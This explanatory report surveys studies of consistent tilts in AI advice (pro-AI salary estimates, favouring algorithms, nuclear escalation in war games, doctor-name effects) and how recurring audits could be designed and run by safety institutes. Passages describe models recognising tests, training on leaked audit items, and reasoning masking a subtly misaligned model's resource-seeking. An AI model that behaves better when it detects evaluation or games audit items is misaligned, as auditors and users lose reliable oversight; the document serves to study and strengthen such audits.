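# Audits of how AI advisors lean: who could run them and what could make their findings binding

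## What is an audit of an AI advisor's lean, and what have such audits found?

An audit of an AI advisor's lean is a structured test of whether the advisor's recommendations favour one kind of option without good reason. An AI advisor is any AI model or product that a person or organisation uses to get recommendations about what to do, such as a chatbot that suggests a degree subject or a system that helps a manager decide which work to automate. Most of these advisors are large language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of text to produce text.

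Many people already ask such models for advice. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in 2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, which presents a study of 1.5 million conversations. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* classifies 49% of messages as "asking", meaning the user wants advice or information. Practical guidance was still among the leading uses in 2026, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*.

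### Terms

A lean is a consistent tilt in advice toward one kind of option, such as automation or escalation, that the facts of the case do not justify. An advisor that steers one student toward machine learning may be right about that student, and even if it is wrong, an auditor can infer little from one mistake about its advice to the next student. To find a lean, the auditor has to compare many similar cases and check whether the errors keep favoring the same kind of option. The auditor also needs a reference point outside the model, such as a recorded wage, to judge whether the facts justify the advice. For example, advice to take an AI job because it pays more is sound if the job does pay more.

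Manipulation differs from a lean in that someone intends to steer the user, as a developer would by instructing its chatbot to push the developer's own products. A lean can come from training data without anyone intending it. The two may look identical from the outside, and a test of a model's answers measures the lean without showing whether anyone intended it.

Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is also consistent, but it differs from a lean. Stanford (2026) described a study in *Science* in which chatbots often affirmed users' conduct in personal disputes, even when that conduct was harmful or illegal. A sycophantic advisor pushes two users with opposite plans in opposite directions, whereas an advisor with a lean pushes both the same way.

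A lean is a propensity, something a model tends to do, rather than a capability, something it is able to do. A model may be able to estimate salaries well and still overestimate them whenever the job involves AI. Because propensities can change with each new version of a model, a recurring audit repeats the same structured test on every new version or at fixed intervals, so that results can be compared over time. A finding has binding force if it creates a duty to answer, reassess, correct or withdraw, with a penalty for failing to do so. An academic paper has no binding force of its own, so a developer can read it and do nothing.

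### The Bar-Ilan study of pro-AI bias

The most detailed test of a lean toward AI is *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026), from Bar-Ilan University in Israel. It examines whether language models favour artificial intelligence as something to study, work in or invest in. The researchers put identical questions to 11 models. Seven were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and four were closed: GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3. No model could search the web, and the researchers turned step-by-step reasoning off or down wherever the settings allowed it. This makes the models easier to compare, but someone who uses a chatbot with search and reasoning switched on may get different advice.

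For the first experiment, Trabelsi and colleagues wrote 100 prompts asking for open-ended recommendations about investment, study, careers and startups, with five questions in each domain and five wordings of each question. A typical prompt asked for the top five fields to study right now. AI appeared in 75.18% of the ranked lists (95% confidence interval 69.00 to 81.09), and where it appeared it usually came first, with a mean rank of 1.23. Nearly every study and startup list included AI, compared with 61.45% of career lists and 41.45% of investment lists.

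Trabelsi and colleagues call this result prominence rather than bias, because there is no authoritative standard for how often AI should appear in such a list. Every prompt also asked for the current "top" or "best" options, or used a similar superlative, and they cite concurrent work in which such wording made models recommend AI more often. AI may also be a good answer to many of these questions. The first experiment therefore does not yet establish a lean as defined here.

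For the second experiment, the researchers used public records as a reference point. The US Department of Labor publishes the applications that employers file to hire foreign specialists on H-1B visas. Each record lists a job title, a location and an annual prevailing wage, which is the standard pay for that kind of work in that area. Because AI and non-AI jobs may differ in industry, location and seniority, the researchers included an AI job only if they could match it with a non-AI job that had the same fiscal year, occupation code, state, industry code, full-time status and wage level. This left 2,004 records, half of them AI jobs, in 655 matched blocks. One of the 11 models had sorted the titles into AI and non-AI, and a human expert who saw only the titles agreed with 190 of the 200 labels checked.

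Each model then estimated the yearly salary for every job without seeing the recorded wage. The researchers computed the error as a percentage of that wage:

error = 100 × (estimate − recorded wage) / recorded wage

Models overestimated pay for AI jobs by 11.03% on average and for the matched jobs by 3.51%. The difference of 7.52 percentage points (confidence interval 6.24 to 8.81) measures the lean, because a model that overestimated both groups equally would be inaccurate without leaning. All 11 models leaned in the same direction, from 4.59 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18.92 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

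A developer has one fairly good argument against the figure. The prompt asked for the salary, while the benchmark was the prevailing wage. If employers pay AI specialists further above the prevailing wage than they pay other staff, some of those 7.52 points would reflect knowledge of the market.

This argument applies less to the follow-up test, which swapped job titles. The test used the 495 blocks that held exactly one AI job and one non-AI job. The researchers took the details of the AI job (occupation, place, industry, year and number of positions) and asked for a salary estimate twice, once under its own title and once under the non-AI job's title. They then did the same with the non-AI job's details. Only the title line of the prompt changed within each comparison, so any difference in the estimate must come from the title. For each comparison, they divided the estimate under the AI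 title by the estimate under the non-AI title. They averaged these ratios on a logarithmic scale, so that a doubling and a halving cancel out.

The AI title raised the predicted salary by 10.17% (confidence interval 8.99 to 11.35). For a job with a predicted salary of $120,000 under the ordinary title, that is about $12,200 more. Recorded wages for the AI jobs in these pairs were only 2.66% higher, so the models' response exceeded the recorded premium by 7.32%. Results were similar for open-weight models (10.54%) and closed models (9.54%).

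The title swap replaces the whole job title, so it cannot isolate the effect of the word "AI", and nobody knows the true salary for a job under a title it never had. But it gives a causal result for named models that others could reproduce from public data, so it would be a sensible choice if one finding from this literature were to go before a regulator.

The third experiment tested whether the models might overrate all high technology, not just AI. The models predicted how many degrees and other credentials a US university or college programme would award in a given year. The researchers compared AI programmes only with those in neighbouring computing fields, such as computer science, networking and cybersecurity. They matched 608 annual programme records on year, award level, region, type and size of institution, and the previous year's awards. Relative to the true counts, the models'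 estimates were 28.47% higher for AI programmes than for programmes in the neighbouring fields (confidence interval 12.80 to 46.32).

This figure is less reliable than the salary result. The true count was zero in 209 of the 608 records, so the researchers had to add one to every count before taking ratios. The excess fell to 14.57% among programmes with a record from the previous year, which suggests that part of the effect comes from new programmes that the models had little information about. The effect still had the same direction in all 11 models, and also when the comparison was with computer science alone.

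Trabelsi and colleagues suggest several possible causes of the lean, though they did not test them. None requires anyone to have planned it. Models learn from public writing, which associates AI with growth and promise. Developers tell models in standing instructions that they are AI assistants. Training on human ratings rewards answers that sound ambitious or agreeable, and text generated by models then becomes part of later training data.

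### Advice to hand work to machines

Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, tested whether models lean toward letting AI do the work, which is different from leaning toward AI as a subject. They used a betting task borrowed from behavioural economics. They showed each of eight models ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, with the actual outcomes, and asked it to bet $100 on either the expert or the algorithm for the next prediction. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The algorithm was the better one in half of the trials, so an unbiased bettor would back it half the time.

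The models favored the algorithm most when forecasting student performance and criminal reoffending, backing it in about 70% of trials. Of the 48 combinations of model and task, 35 showed a significant tilt toward the algorithm. When Bo and colleagues relabelled both predictors as algorithms, the models as a group showed no consistent preference. Because the experimenters set the accuracy of each predictor, the unjustified part of the tilt is unusually easy to see.

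When asked directly, however, every one of the same models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, by average margins of 5 to 31 points on a scale from 1 to 100. An audit based only on these ratings would have reported the opposite lean, toward humans.

Those results date from mid-2024. In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated both tests on six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer models were much better at picking the stronger predictor, and the tilt toward algorithms in their bets had shrunk to borderline significance (p = 0.06). The ratings had reversed direction, with all six models now rating the algorithm above the human more often than chance would produce. Both leans shifted within about eighteen months, which is a strong argument for recurring audits.

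*Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2026) covers more recent models. The researchers had 800 people and 21 language models play a manager who assigns projects either to an AI system or to a human worker. The manager knew how accurate each would be and how much the worker would enjoy the task. From the choices, the researchers calculated an exchange rate, the number of points of enjoyment needed to outweigh one point of accuracy. For people, the rate was 3.46 when the instructions left out the stakes, 2.96 for low-stakes projects and 6.11 for high-stakes ones.

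The models moved in the same direction as people, but much further. At low stakes, 17 of the 21 models gave more weight to enjoyment than people did, and at high stakes, 19 gave more weight to accuracy. Five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, never let enjoyment override accuracy in a high-stakes project. Whether this difference from human judgement is a lean depends on whether one thinks the people had the balance right. Collins and colleagues decline to say how a manager should decide. The results suggest, though, that a manager who followed the models' advice would give more of the important work to AI as AI systems became more accurate, regardless of how staff felt about it.

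### Escalation in simulated crises

Research on military advice started earlier. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, which found that most models escalated in war games between invented nations. They did so suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases went as far as using nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models' responses could be more aggressive. The models in both studies are now well out of date.

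In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises totaling 329 turns. Both sides made nuclear threats or other nuclear signals in 95% of the games. Claude crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. The models could also choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal gesture to complete surrender, but none ever did.

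However, the results depended heavily on the setting. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The models were also playing to win against an opponent, which is different from advising a government.

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the data company Scale AI, came closer to testing advice. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, and eight models recommended a course of action from a fixed list. Each model answered all versions of each scenario five times, with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers. The lowest share came from ERNIE and the highest from GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of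 these answers recommended threats, and every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time.

These rates do not prove that the models lean, for two reasons. First, the answers were unstable. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and 78% of the nuclear answers from DeepSeek, one of the two most escalatory models, came from prompts that also drew non-nuclear answers on other runs. Second, the prompts have no correct answers. Models recommended nuclear options in 31% of cases when they advised North Korea and in about 10% when they advised the United States, but Jensen and colleagues point out that such differences may be strategically appropriate, since states have different nuclear doctrines. They therefore use the word "tendency" and avoid "bias".

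According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

The evidence on escalation shows tendencies that vary by model and by question. The evidence on AI-related options is firmer because auditors can check models' answers against wages and accuracy rates.

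### Why a small lean may matter

A lean of a few per cent can matter in a widely used model, which gives everyone the same lean. It would hardly matter in a single human adviser, because different advisers' errors partly cancel across a country, as when one careers counsellor overrates law and another overrates medicine. In the Bar-Ilan study, all 11 models leaned the same way, so a user who switched to a competitor would not escape the lean. Suppose, for illustration, that ten million people ask about their careers and the lean changes the decision of one in a hundred. A hundred thousand people then move in the same direction, and none of them could tell from their own conversation that the advice was skewed.

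This arithmetic assumes that advice changes what people do, and the evidence for that is mixed. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a UK AI Security Institute trial with 2,302 participants, in which 75% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o later said they had followed its advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined real donation decisions instead of self-reports. Participants rated AI advisors as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but their donations did not differ from those of people who had received no advice.

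Repeated use may have slower effects. In *Tailored to you*, a five-day study with 992 participants, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) reported that taking advice from AI can affect how willing people say they are to ask other humans. They also cite an experiment in which people mostly rejected moral advice that came with poor reasons, so users do not follow advice blindly. Nobody has measured how far a lean like the one in the title swap alters actual career or pay decisions, and Trabelsi and colleagues list this as future work.

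*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that users may mistake value-laden advice for neutral information and so adopt values they never chose. It also acknowledges that AI advice gives more people access to expertise and can improve poor decisions. An audit does not assume that the advice is bad overall.

Some of this research is motivated by a much larger worry about AI replacing people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human work and judgement, and that competition will push decision-makers to hand both to AI until people permanently lose influence. Advice that leans toward automation could plausibly add to that pressure, though this is an inference from their argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios,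 points out that the scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress.

### Who might run the audits

Four kinds of body could plausibly test for leans again and again:

- Government AI safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, test advanced models on behalf of the state.
- Accredited private auditors would be firms that examine AI products for a fee, with a recognised body vouching for their competence.
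- Academic researchers can send questions to a model through its API, the programming interface that developers sell access to.
- Consumer-protection agencies enforce the law against unfair and deceptive business practices.

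## What must a repeated audit get right, whoever runs it?

All four bodies would face the same technical problems. An auditor has to decide what unbiased advice would look like, keep successive results comparable, collect enough answers to tell a real change from chance, and test the system people actually use.

### The reference point

Nobody knows how often good advice should recommend AI, so Trabelsi and colleagues did not call the frequency of AI in their lists a bias. An auditor could look for a reference point in five places, each of which has a weakness.

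Official statistics are the firmest benchmark, since a developer can check them. But they record facts such as wages, not which degree a student should have chosen. They also cover only the past. The wage records in the Bar-Ilan study end in fiscal year 2025, while someone who picks a degree now will be looking for work around 2030. A developer could therefore defend advice that favors AI by calling it a forecast, but that defense would not work for the salary estimates, because the prompts for those estimates stated the year.

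An auditor can use a matched pair to test advice without knowing the correct answer. The auditor asks the same question twice, changes one detail that should not matter, and checks whether the advice changes. This works well for a detail like a doctor's surname but less well for a job title, which may properly affect pay, so Trabelsi and colleagues had to compare the models' response with the recorded pay gap.

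Models also react to almost any rewording. *Compared to What?* (2026) proposes comparing the effect of a changed detail with the effect of a paraphrase that alters about as much text. On one medical dataset, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant against that baseline. An audit based on matched pairs therefore needs paraphrases as a control. This problem affects the job-title result less than most, because random reactions to wording would tend to cancel out across 495 pairs.

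A panel of careers advisers or economists could extend the audit to open-ended advice. The auditor would put the same questions to the panel and the model and measure how far the model's answers depart from the panel's. But experts disagree, and they may have absorbed the same enthusiasm for AI that models pick up from public writing. Human answers also do not establish what is right, a question that Collins and colleagues left open. Expert opinion changes too, so if the gap widened after two years, the auditor would have to work out whether the panel's answers or the model's had changed.

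Comparing models with each other takes little effort and needs no outside data, but it only finds models that differ from the rest. In the salary test, where every model leaned toward AI, this method would have made the model with the smallest lean look neutral.

The standard a developer would find hardest to reject is its own model specification, the published statement of how its model should behave. If the specification promises impartial advice, a lean breaks that promise. But such a general promise doesn't set how often AI should appear in a list of careers. Specifications also differ between developers, so the same lean might breach one and comply with another, and a developer can rewrite its specification between audits.

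A matched pair checked against official statistics is the strongest choice for a finding that a developer is likely to contest, but it limits the audit to narrow questions such as salaries. Open-ended advice is still worth tracking, because an auditor can detect a change between versions without knowing the correct rate. AI models often grade audit answers, and Kaplan (2026) similarly argues in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that a grader's biases cancel out if they are the same before and after the change. However, tracking changes would miss a lean that stays constant.

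### A randomised audit of doctor recommendations

Gillani and Baig (2026) extended the matched pair to many details at once in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* They showed a model five invented family doctors at a time and asked it to choose one for a patient. Each doctor's card gave a name, patient rating, number of reviews, fee and several other details. They drew every detail at random and independently of the others. Highly rated doctors were therefore no more likely than others to be cheap or to have a woman's name, so any difference in how often models chose them must come from the rating itself. Social scientists call this a conjoint experiment.

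Seven models each worked through 3,024 of these lists, which covered three kinds of patient and nine wordings of the request. These runs and shorter ones under altered conditions, such as a reversed card layout, produced 40,068 scored answers.

By chance, a model would choose each doctor 20% of the time. A rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 raised a doctor's chance of being chosen by 31.4 percentage points, and a fee of $190 instead of $90 lowered it by 20.0. Both effects are reasonable. Names should have had no effect, but a woman's name added 2.5 points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 3.2). Compared with names that suggest a White doctor, South Asian names added 2.9 points, Hispanic names 2.8 and Black names 1.3. Being listed fifth instead of first lowered a doctor's chance by 6.2 points.

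These tilts go in the opposite direction from the discrimination that similar experiments have found among people, so an auditor who tested only for bias against women and minorities would have missed them. Asking the models for their reasons would not have revealed the tilts either, because at most 0.03% of the reasons they gave mentioned gender or ethnicity.

The exact figures should be read with some caution. Models also chose different names within the same group at different rates, so part of the effect may come from particular names rather than the group. Six of the seven models were small open-weight models and the other was GPT-4o mini, and none resembles the assistants most patients use today.

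For a repeated audit, Gillani and Baig's method matters more than their numbers. They generated the lists of doctors once, stored a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change to the file, and fixed their analysis plan before analysing the main data. They argue that auditors should rerun this frozen test at every release, because an update can silently change how much weight a model gives each detail, so a verdict on one version may not hold for the next. Their results give this some support. The tilt toward women's names ranged from almost nothing in one model to clearly positive in others. In an informal pilot, four Claude models chose doctors with East Asian names 31% to 36% of the time, a preference that the seven main models did not show, although each Claude model saw only 50 lists.

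### Fixed or fresh questions

A fixed test makes results comparable over time, but its questions can leak into training data. Models may then score better because they were trained on the test items or close paraphrases of them, as Wang, Baumann and colleagues note in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026). A developer that trained on a published audit, deliberately or not, could end up with a model that answers the audit's questions evenly but still leans as before on other questions.

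Keeping the questions secret gives only limited protection, because an auditor who works through an API sends every question to the developer's servers on the first run. If the auditor writes new questions for each run, the developer won't have seen them in advance, but the scores become harder to compare because a change may come from the new questions.

A randomised design allows a compromise, though Gillani and Baig propose only the frozen version. The auditor could fix the rules that generate the questions and, at each release, run both an unchanged core and a new set generated by the same rules. If the lean shrank on the core but not on the new set, leakage would be the likely reason. Official records suit this approach because they add wage data each year that older models cannot have been trained on.

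A frozen test can also stop working on new kinds of model. Gillani and Baig had to drop an eighth model, deepseek-r1:7b, because it used its whole output allowance on reasoning before it named a doctor. A recurring audit therefore needs a rule, written in advance, for changing the format and running the old and new formats side by side at least once.

### How many answers an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to detect a fall in the share of lists that include AI, from 75% to 70%. By the usual standards, the test should have a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If each version answers its own random sample of questions, the number of answers needed per version is:

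n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

The first bracket reflects the two error standards, and the second measures how much yes-or-no results vary by chance. The divisor is the square of the change, so detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many answers. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, automates this kind of calculation.

The figure of 1,250 assumes that the answers are independent. Auditors often put each question in several wordings, so that a result does not hang on one phrasing, and answers to different wordings of one question tend to agree. With m wordings and a correlation r between their answers, the requirement grows by this factor:

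1 + (m − 1) × r

Five wordings and a correlation of 0.5 give a factor of 3, so the auditor needs about 3,750 answers per version, or 750 questions in five wordings each. Kaplan found that correlated paraphrases multiplied the variance of his comparisons by up to three, so this allowance is realistic.

Reusing the same questions brings the number down. Some questions draw an AI recommendation from almost any version, and a comparison question by question removes that shared variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the relation:

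variance of the difference = variance of old score + variance of new score − 2 × covariance

If the two versions' scores on each question correlate at 0.5, the variance roughly halves, and the auditor needs about 375 questions instead of 750. At a correlation of 0.8, the auditor needs about 150. This is a strong practical reason to keep a fixed core of questions.

By this standard, existing tests are too small to track a single model over time. The open-ended experiment by Trabelsi and colleagues asked each model 20 questions in five wordings, which suited their aim of averaging over 11 models. If both correlations were 0.5, a rerun on one model's successor could reliably detect a change only if it was at least a little over 20 points.

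Answers also vary when nothing has changed. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots 117 real shopping questions three times each. On average, two ChatGPT answers to the same question shared only 18% of their recommended products, although inconsistent product names make this an underestimate.

Miller advises against removing this variation by setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero, because that alters the behaviour under study and can even increase the variation between questions. Kaplan instead recommends a null test, in which each version answers every question twice. The gap between the two sets of answers shows how much apparent change is noise. He also recommends that an audit that finds no change report how large a change it could have missed.

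### Testing the system people use

A model can change while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) warns that many updates happen silently. According to Kaplan, the study's researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Some APIs offer dated model versions, so an auditor can test the same version each time. But the public may be using a different one. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of mental-health information from three developers, reports that none of them discloses which version people get when they use its free product without logging in.

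The consumer product also adds instructions to the model that an API user does not see, such as a hidden system prompt and rules for using tools. Wang and colleagues sent identical questions to seven chatbot systems and to the closest matching APIs between March and May 2026. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the APIs, but the gap reached 28.4 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a test of sycophancy.

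Wang and colleagues then added published approximations of the system prompts to their API requests. The average gap, ignoring direction, fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. They could not confirm that each API served the same model as the chatbot, so part of the gap may come from differences between models. Whatever the cause, the gap is as large as the five-point change in the example above, so an auditor cannot substitute API results for results from the product.

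The advice itself may differ less between the API and the consumer product than these scores suggest. *Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT with the matching API on 50 patients' questions. Length, layout and readability differed clearly, and some differences reversed between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. The clinical content differed much less. For GPT-5.3, an answer from the website and one from the API shared about 62% of the medical concepts they added, compared with 65% for two answers from the same source. Nobody has yet tested whether a lean differs between the two, so an auditor would need to run at least part of the test on the consumer product.

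That takes longer. Wang and colleagues asked at most 150 questions every three hours to avoid burdening the chatbot websites. At that rate, 3,750 answers would take about three days.

Memory and personalisation are harder to cover. Wang and colleagues and Pu and colleagues switched these features off to get a clean comparison, but many people use them. Pu and colleagues expect them to widen the gap, and cite a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT tailored health answers to a user's religion and failed to recommend urgent care for a blood clot in the lung. An auditor could create test accounts with invented histories, such as a nurse's and a programmer's, and ask the same careers question from each. These accounts would cover only a small part of the variety among real users.

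An audit should also test a model with reasoning switched on and off, and report the results separately, because the setting can affect the model's answers. Kaplan trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice of which three-quarters was subtly harmful, then tested whether it would turn down extra resources and influence it did not need. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked like those of a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, it gave the desired answer 30 points less often than that copy. It is unknown whether reasoning hides a lean in the same way.

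### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project with co-authors from the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, and the newest closed model from each developer did best.

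This measures whether a model can spot a test when asked, but the model may not think about it unprompted. Evidence on whether awareness changes behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of an advanced model because the model so often remarked that it was in a test. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found little change in behaviour when models make such remarks. Kaplan found that his questions looked very much like tests, but that drift was no lower on the most test-like ones than on the rest.

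Audits of everyday advice are probably less likely than audits of dangerous behaviour to be distorted by models recognising the test and changing their answers. A question about which subject to study looks like thousands of others and gives few clues about which answer an auditor would prefer. That protection would weaken if an audit became well known and developers trained their models to do well on it. Auditors can reduce the risk by using questions that real people wrote, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did, and by reporting how easily models recognise the questions as a test.

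### A checklist for the four bodies

Technical quality is only part of what a recurring audit needs. Seven questions apply to each candidate body:

- Mandate: does its remit cover leans in ordinary advice, or only dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons?
- Access: can it test the consumer product as well as the API, and find out which version it is testing?
- Independence: could a developer punish an unwelcome finding by withdrawing fees, funding or access?
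- Skill: can its staff choose a defensible reference point, build the controls and work out the sample size?
- Continuity: can it run the same test at every release for years, after the original team has left?
- Right to publish: can it release a finding without the developer's consent?
- Power to compel: can it demand information from a developer, or require a response to a finding?

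## Could government AI safety institutes run these audits?

In principle, a government AI safety institute is close to an ideal auditor. It employs professional model testers, and taxpayers fund it, so a developer cannot punish an unwelcome finding by withholding fees. Some developers let institutes test models before release, and staff with security clearance can work with classified material. The two institutes with the most published testing are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

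UK AISI has already done much of what an audit of leans would require. Its researchers ran the trial of personal advice from GPT-4o. It also tests propensities, and has tried out methods for this on three Anthropic models, including a then-unreleased version of Opus 4.5. It describes finding out whether a model will misbehave as a much harder scientific problem than finding out what the model can do.

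With early access, the developer could correct a lean before the public received the advice, and the institute would know exactly which version it had tested, which outsiders often cannot find out. AISI can sometimes read a model's full reasoning. An auditor could then check whether the reasoning of a model that recommends an AI career ever includes the evidence against one, although the doctor experiment showed that models' stated reasons can leave out what drives their choices.

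### A remit centred on security

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, repeated this ten days later in a letter to a parliamentary committee (*Letter AI Security Institute*, 2025) and wrote that others were dealing with those matters. The risks he listed for the institute were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

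It is unclear whether this excludes a lean toward AI. "Bias" in such statements usually means unfair treatment of groups of people, and a chatbot that overestimates pay for AI jobs does not do that. But careers advice is not on Kyle's list of security risks, so an AISI team that wanted to audit it would probably struggle to justify the time.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned" by the change, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. His worry seems reasonable given what Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Many British regulators handle some harms from AI, but no single body coordinates them, and the committee warned that people fall into the gaps. A lean in ordinary AI advice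 could easily go unaddressed for the same reason.

AISI still studies how AI influences people. The trial on personal advice dates from 2025, the year AISI was renamed. It measured whether people follow a model's advice, whereas an audit would measure which way the advice leans. The same researchers could plausibly measure both and estimate how many decisions a lean changes.

### Access, money and legal powers

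AISI cannot compel a developer to do anything. It is not a regulator, and the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced models, as the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee listed ten gaps in British arrangements, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain models, require incident reports or halt a deployment.

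Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 showed how much AISI's testing depends on developers' goodwill. Anthropic declined to give AISI the model for testing before release but gave access to similar US organisations, according to a *Financial Times* report that Kelly (2026) summarised in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI had not previously been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

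The release came four weeks after AISI had publicly reported an embarrassing incident involving an earlier Anthropic model. That timing does not prove retaliation. Politics is another possible explanation, because the US had temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 in June. AISI was able to test Mythos 5.1 by October, so it lost only early access.

Losing early access would harm an audit of everyday advice less than a test of hacking skills, because AISI can question a chatbot as any customer can once it is released to the public. AISI would still need the developer's help to learn which version it was testing or to see the model's full reasoning.

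CAISI is in a weaker position. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That would probably still pay for several thousand questions per model version, so money need not rule CAISI out.

The centre's instability is a bigger problem for an audit that must run for years. The government hired and fired a director within days in April 2026, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has had no permanent leader since. It has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though its published evaluations carry the name CAISI.

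Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. More money would help the centre grow but would not protect a finding that the White House disliked.

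Congress could give CAISI a permanent legal basis. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to write the centre into law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). This would help the centre last, but would not by itself oblige developers to respond to its findings.

### A government test for political lean

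CAISI has already run something close to an audit of how AI models lean. In 2025 it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, as Axios reported in *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Most of the evaluation dealt with cost and security, but in one part the evaluators asked politically sensitive questions and counted how often each model repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

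DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the US models, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. The underlying rates are less dramatic than that ratio. DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Because the rates differ by language, an audit run only in English could miss much of a model's lean.

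CAISI later reported a "CCP alignment score" for Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, alongside scores for GPT-5 and a model from Alibaba. This shows that a government body can quantify a political tilt and compare it across companies. The test measured what models say about politics rather than what they recommend, so it is a precedent for auditing advice only by inference.

CAISI does not appear to have made the test a regular part of its evaluations. When it evaluated DeepSeek V4 in 2026, it listed the domains as cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A recurring audit would need to include the political questions in every round to show whether the tilt was growing or shrinking.

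### Who decides which leans to look for

The evaluation of DeepSeek also shows the main danger of leaving audits to governments. CAISI counted only misleading Chinese talking points, so a US model that repeated misleading American ones would have scored well. Even if the finding about DeepSeek is correct, it can give a lopsided picture of which models lean.

Governments may also avoid looking for leans that suit them. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that AI could drive a new era of economic growth and that Britain should seize the opportunity. A minister with that goal has little reason to commission a test of whether chatbots push people too hard toward AI. Such governments may therefore be least eager to measure this lean, which has the firmest evidence behind it. This is an inference from their incentives, and neither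 institute is known to have refused such a test.

Defenders of state audits can reply that publishing the methods limits this danger. If an institute releases its questions and scoring rules, researchers can run the same test on domestic models or write an equivalent test about their own government's narratives. Using new questions in each round would reduce the risk that developers train on the published ones.

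Joint testing is another safeguard. Governments set up an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, with the UK and the US among the founding members. If several institutes ran an audit together, they would have to agree on which leans to look for, and no single government could suppress the result because the others would also have it. AISI and CAISI have already tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 together and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks.

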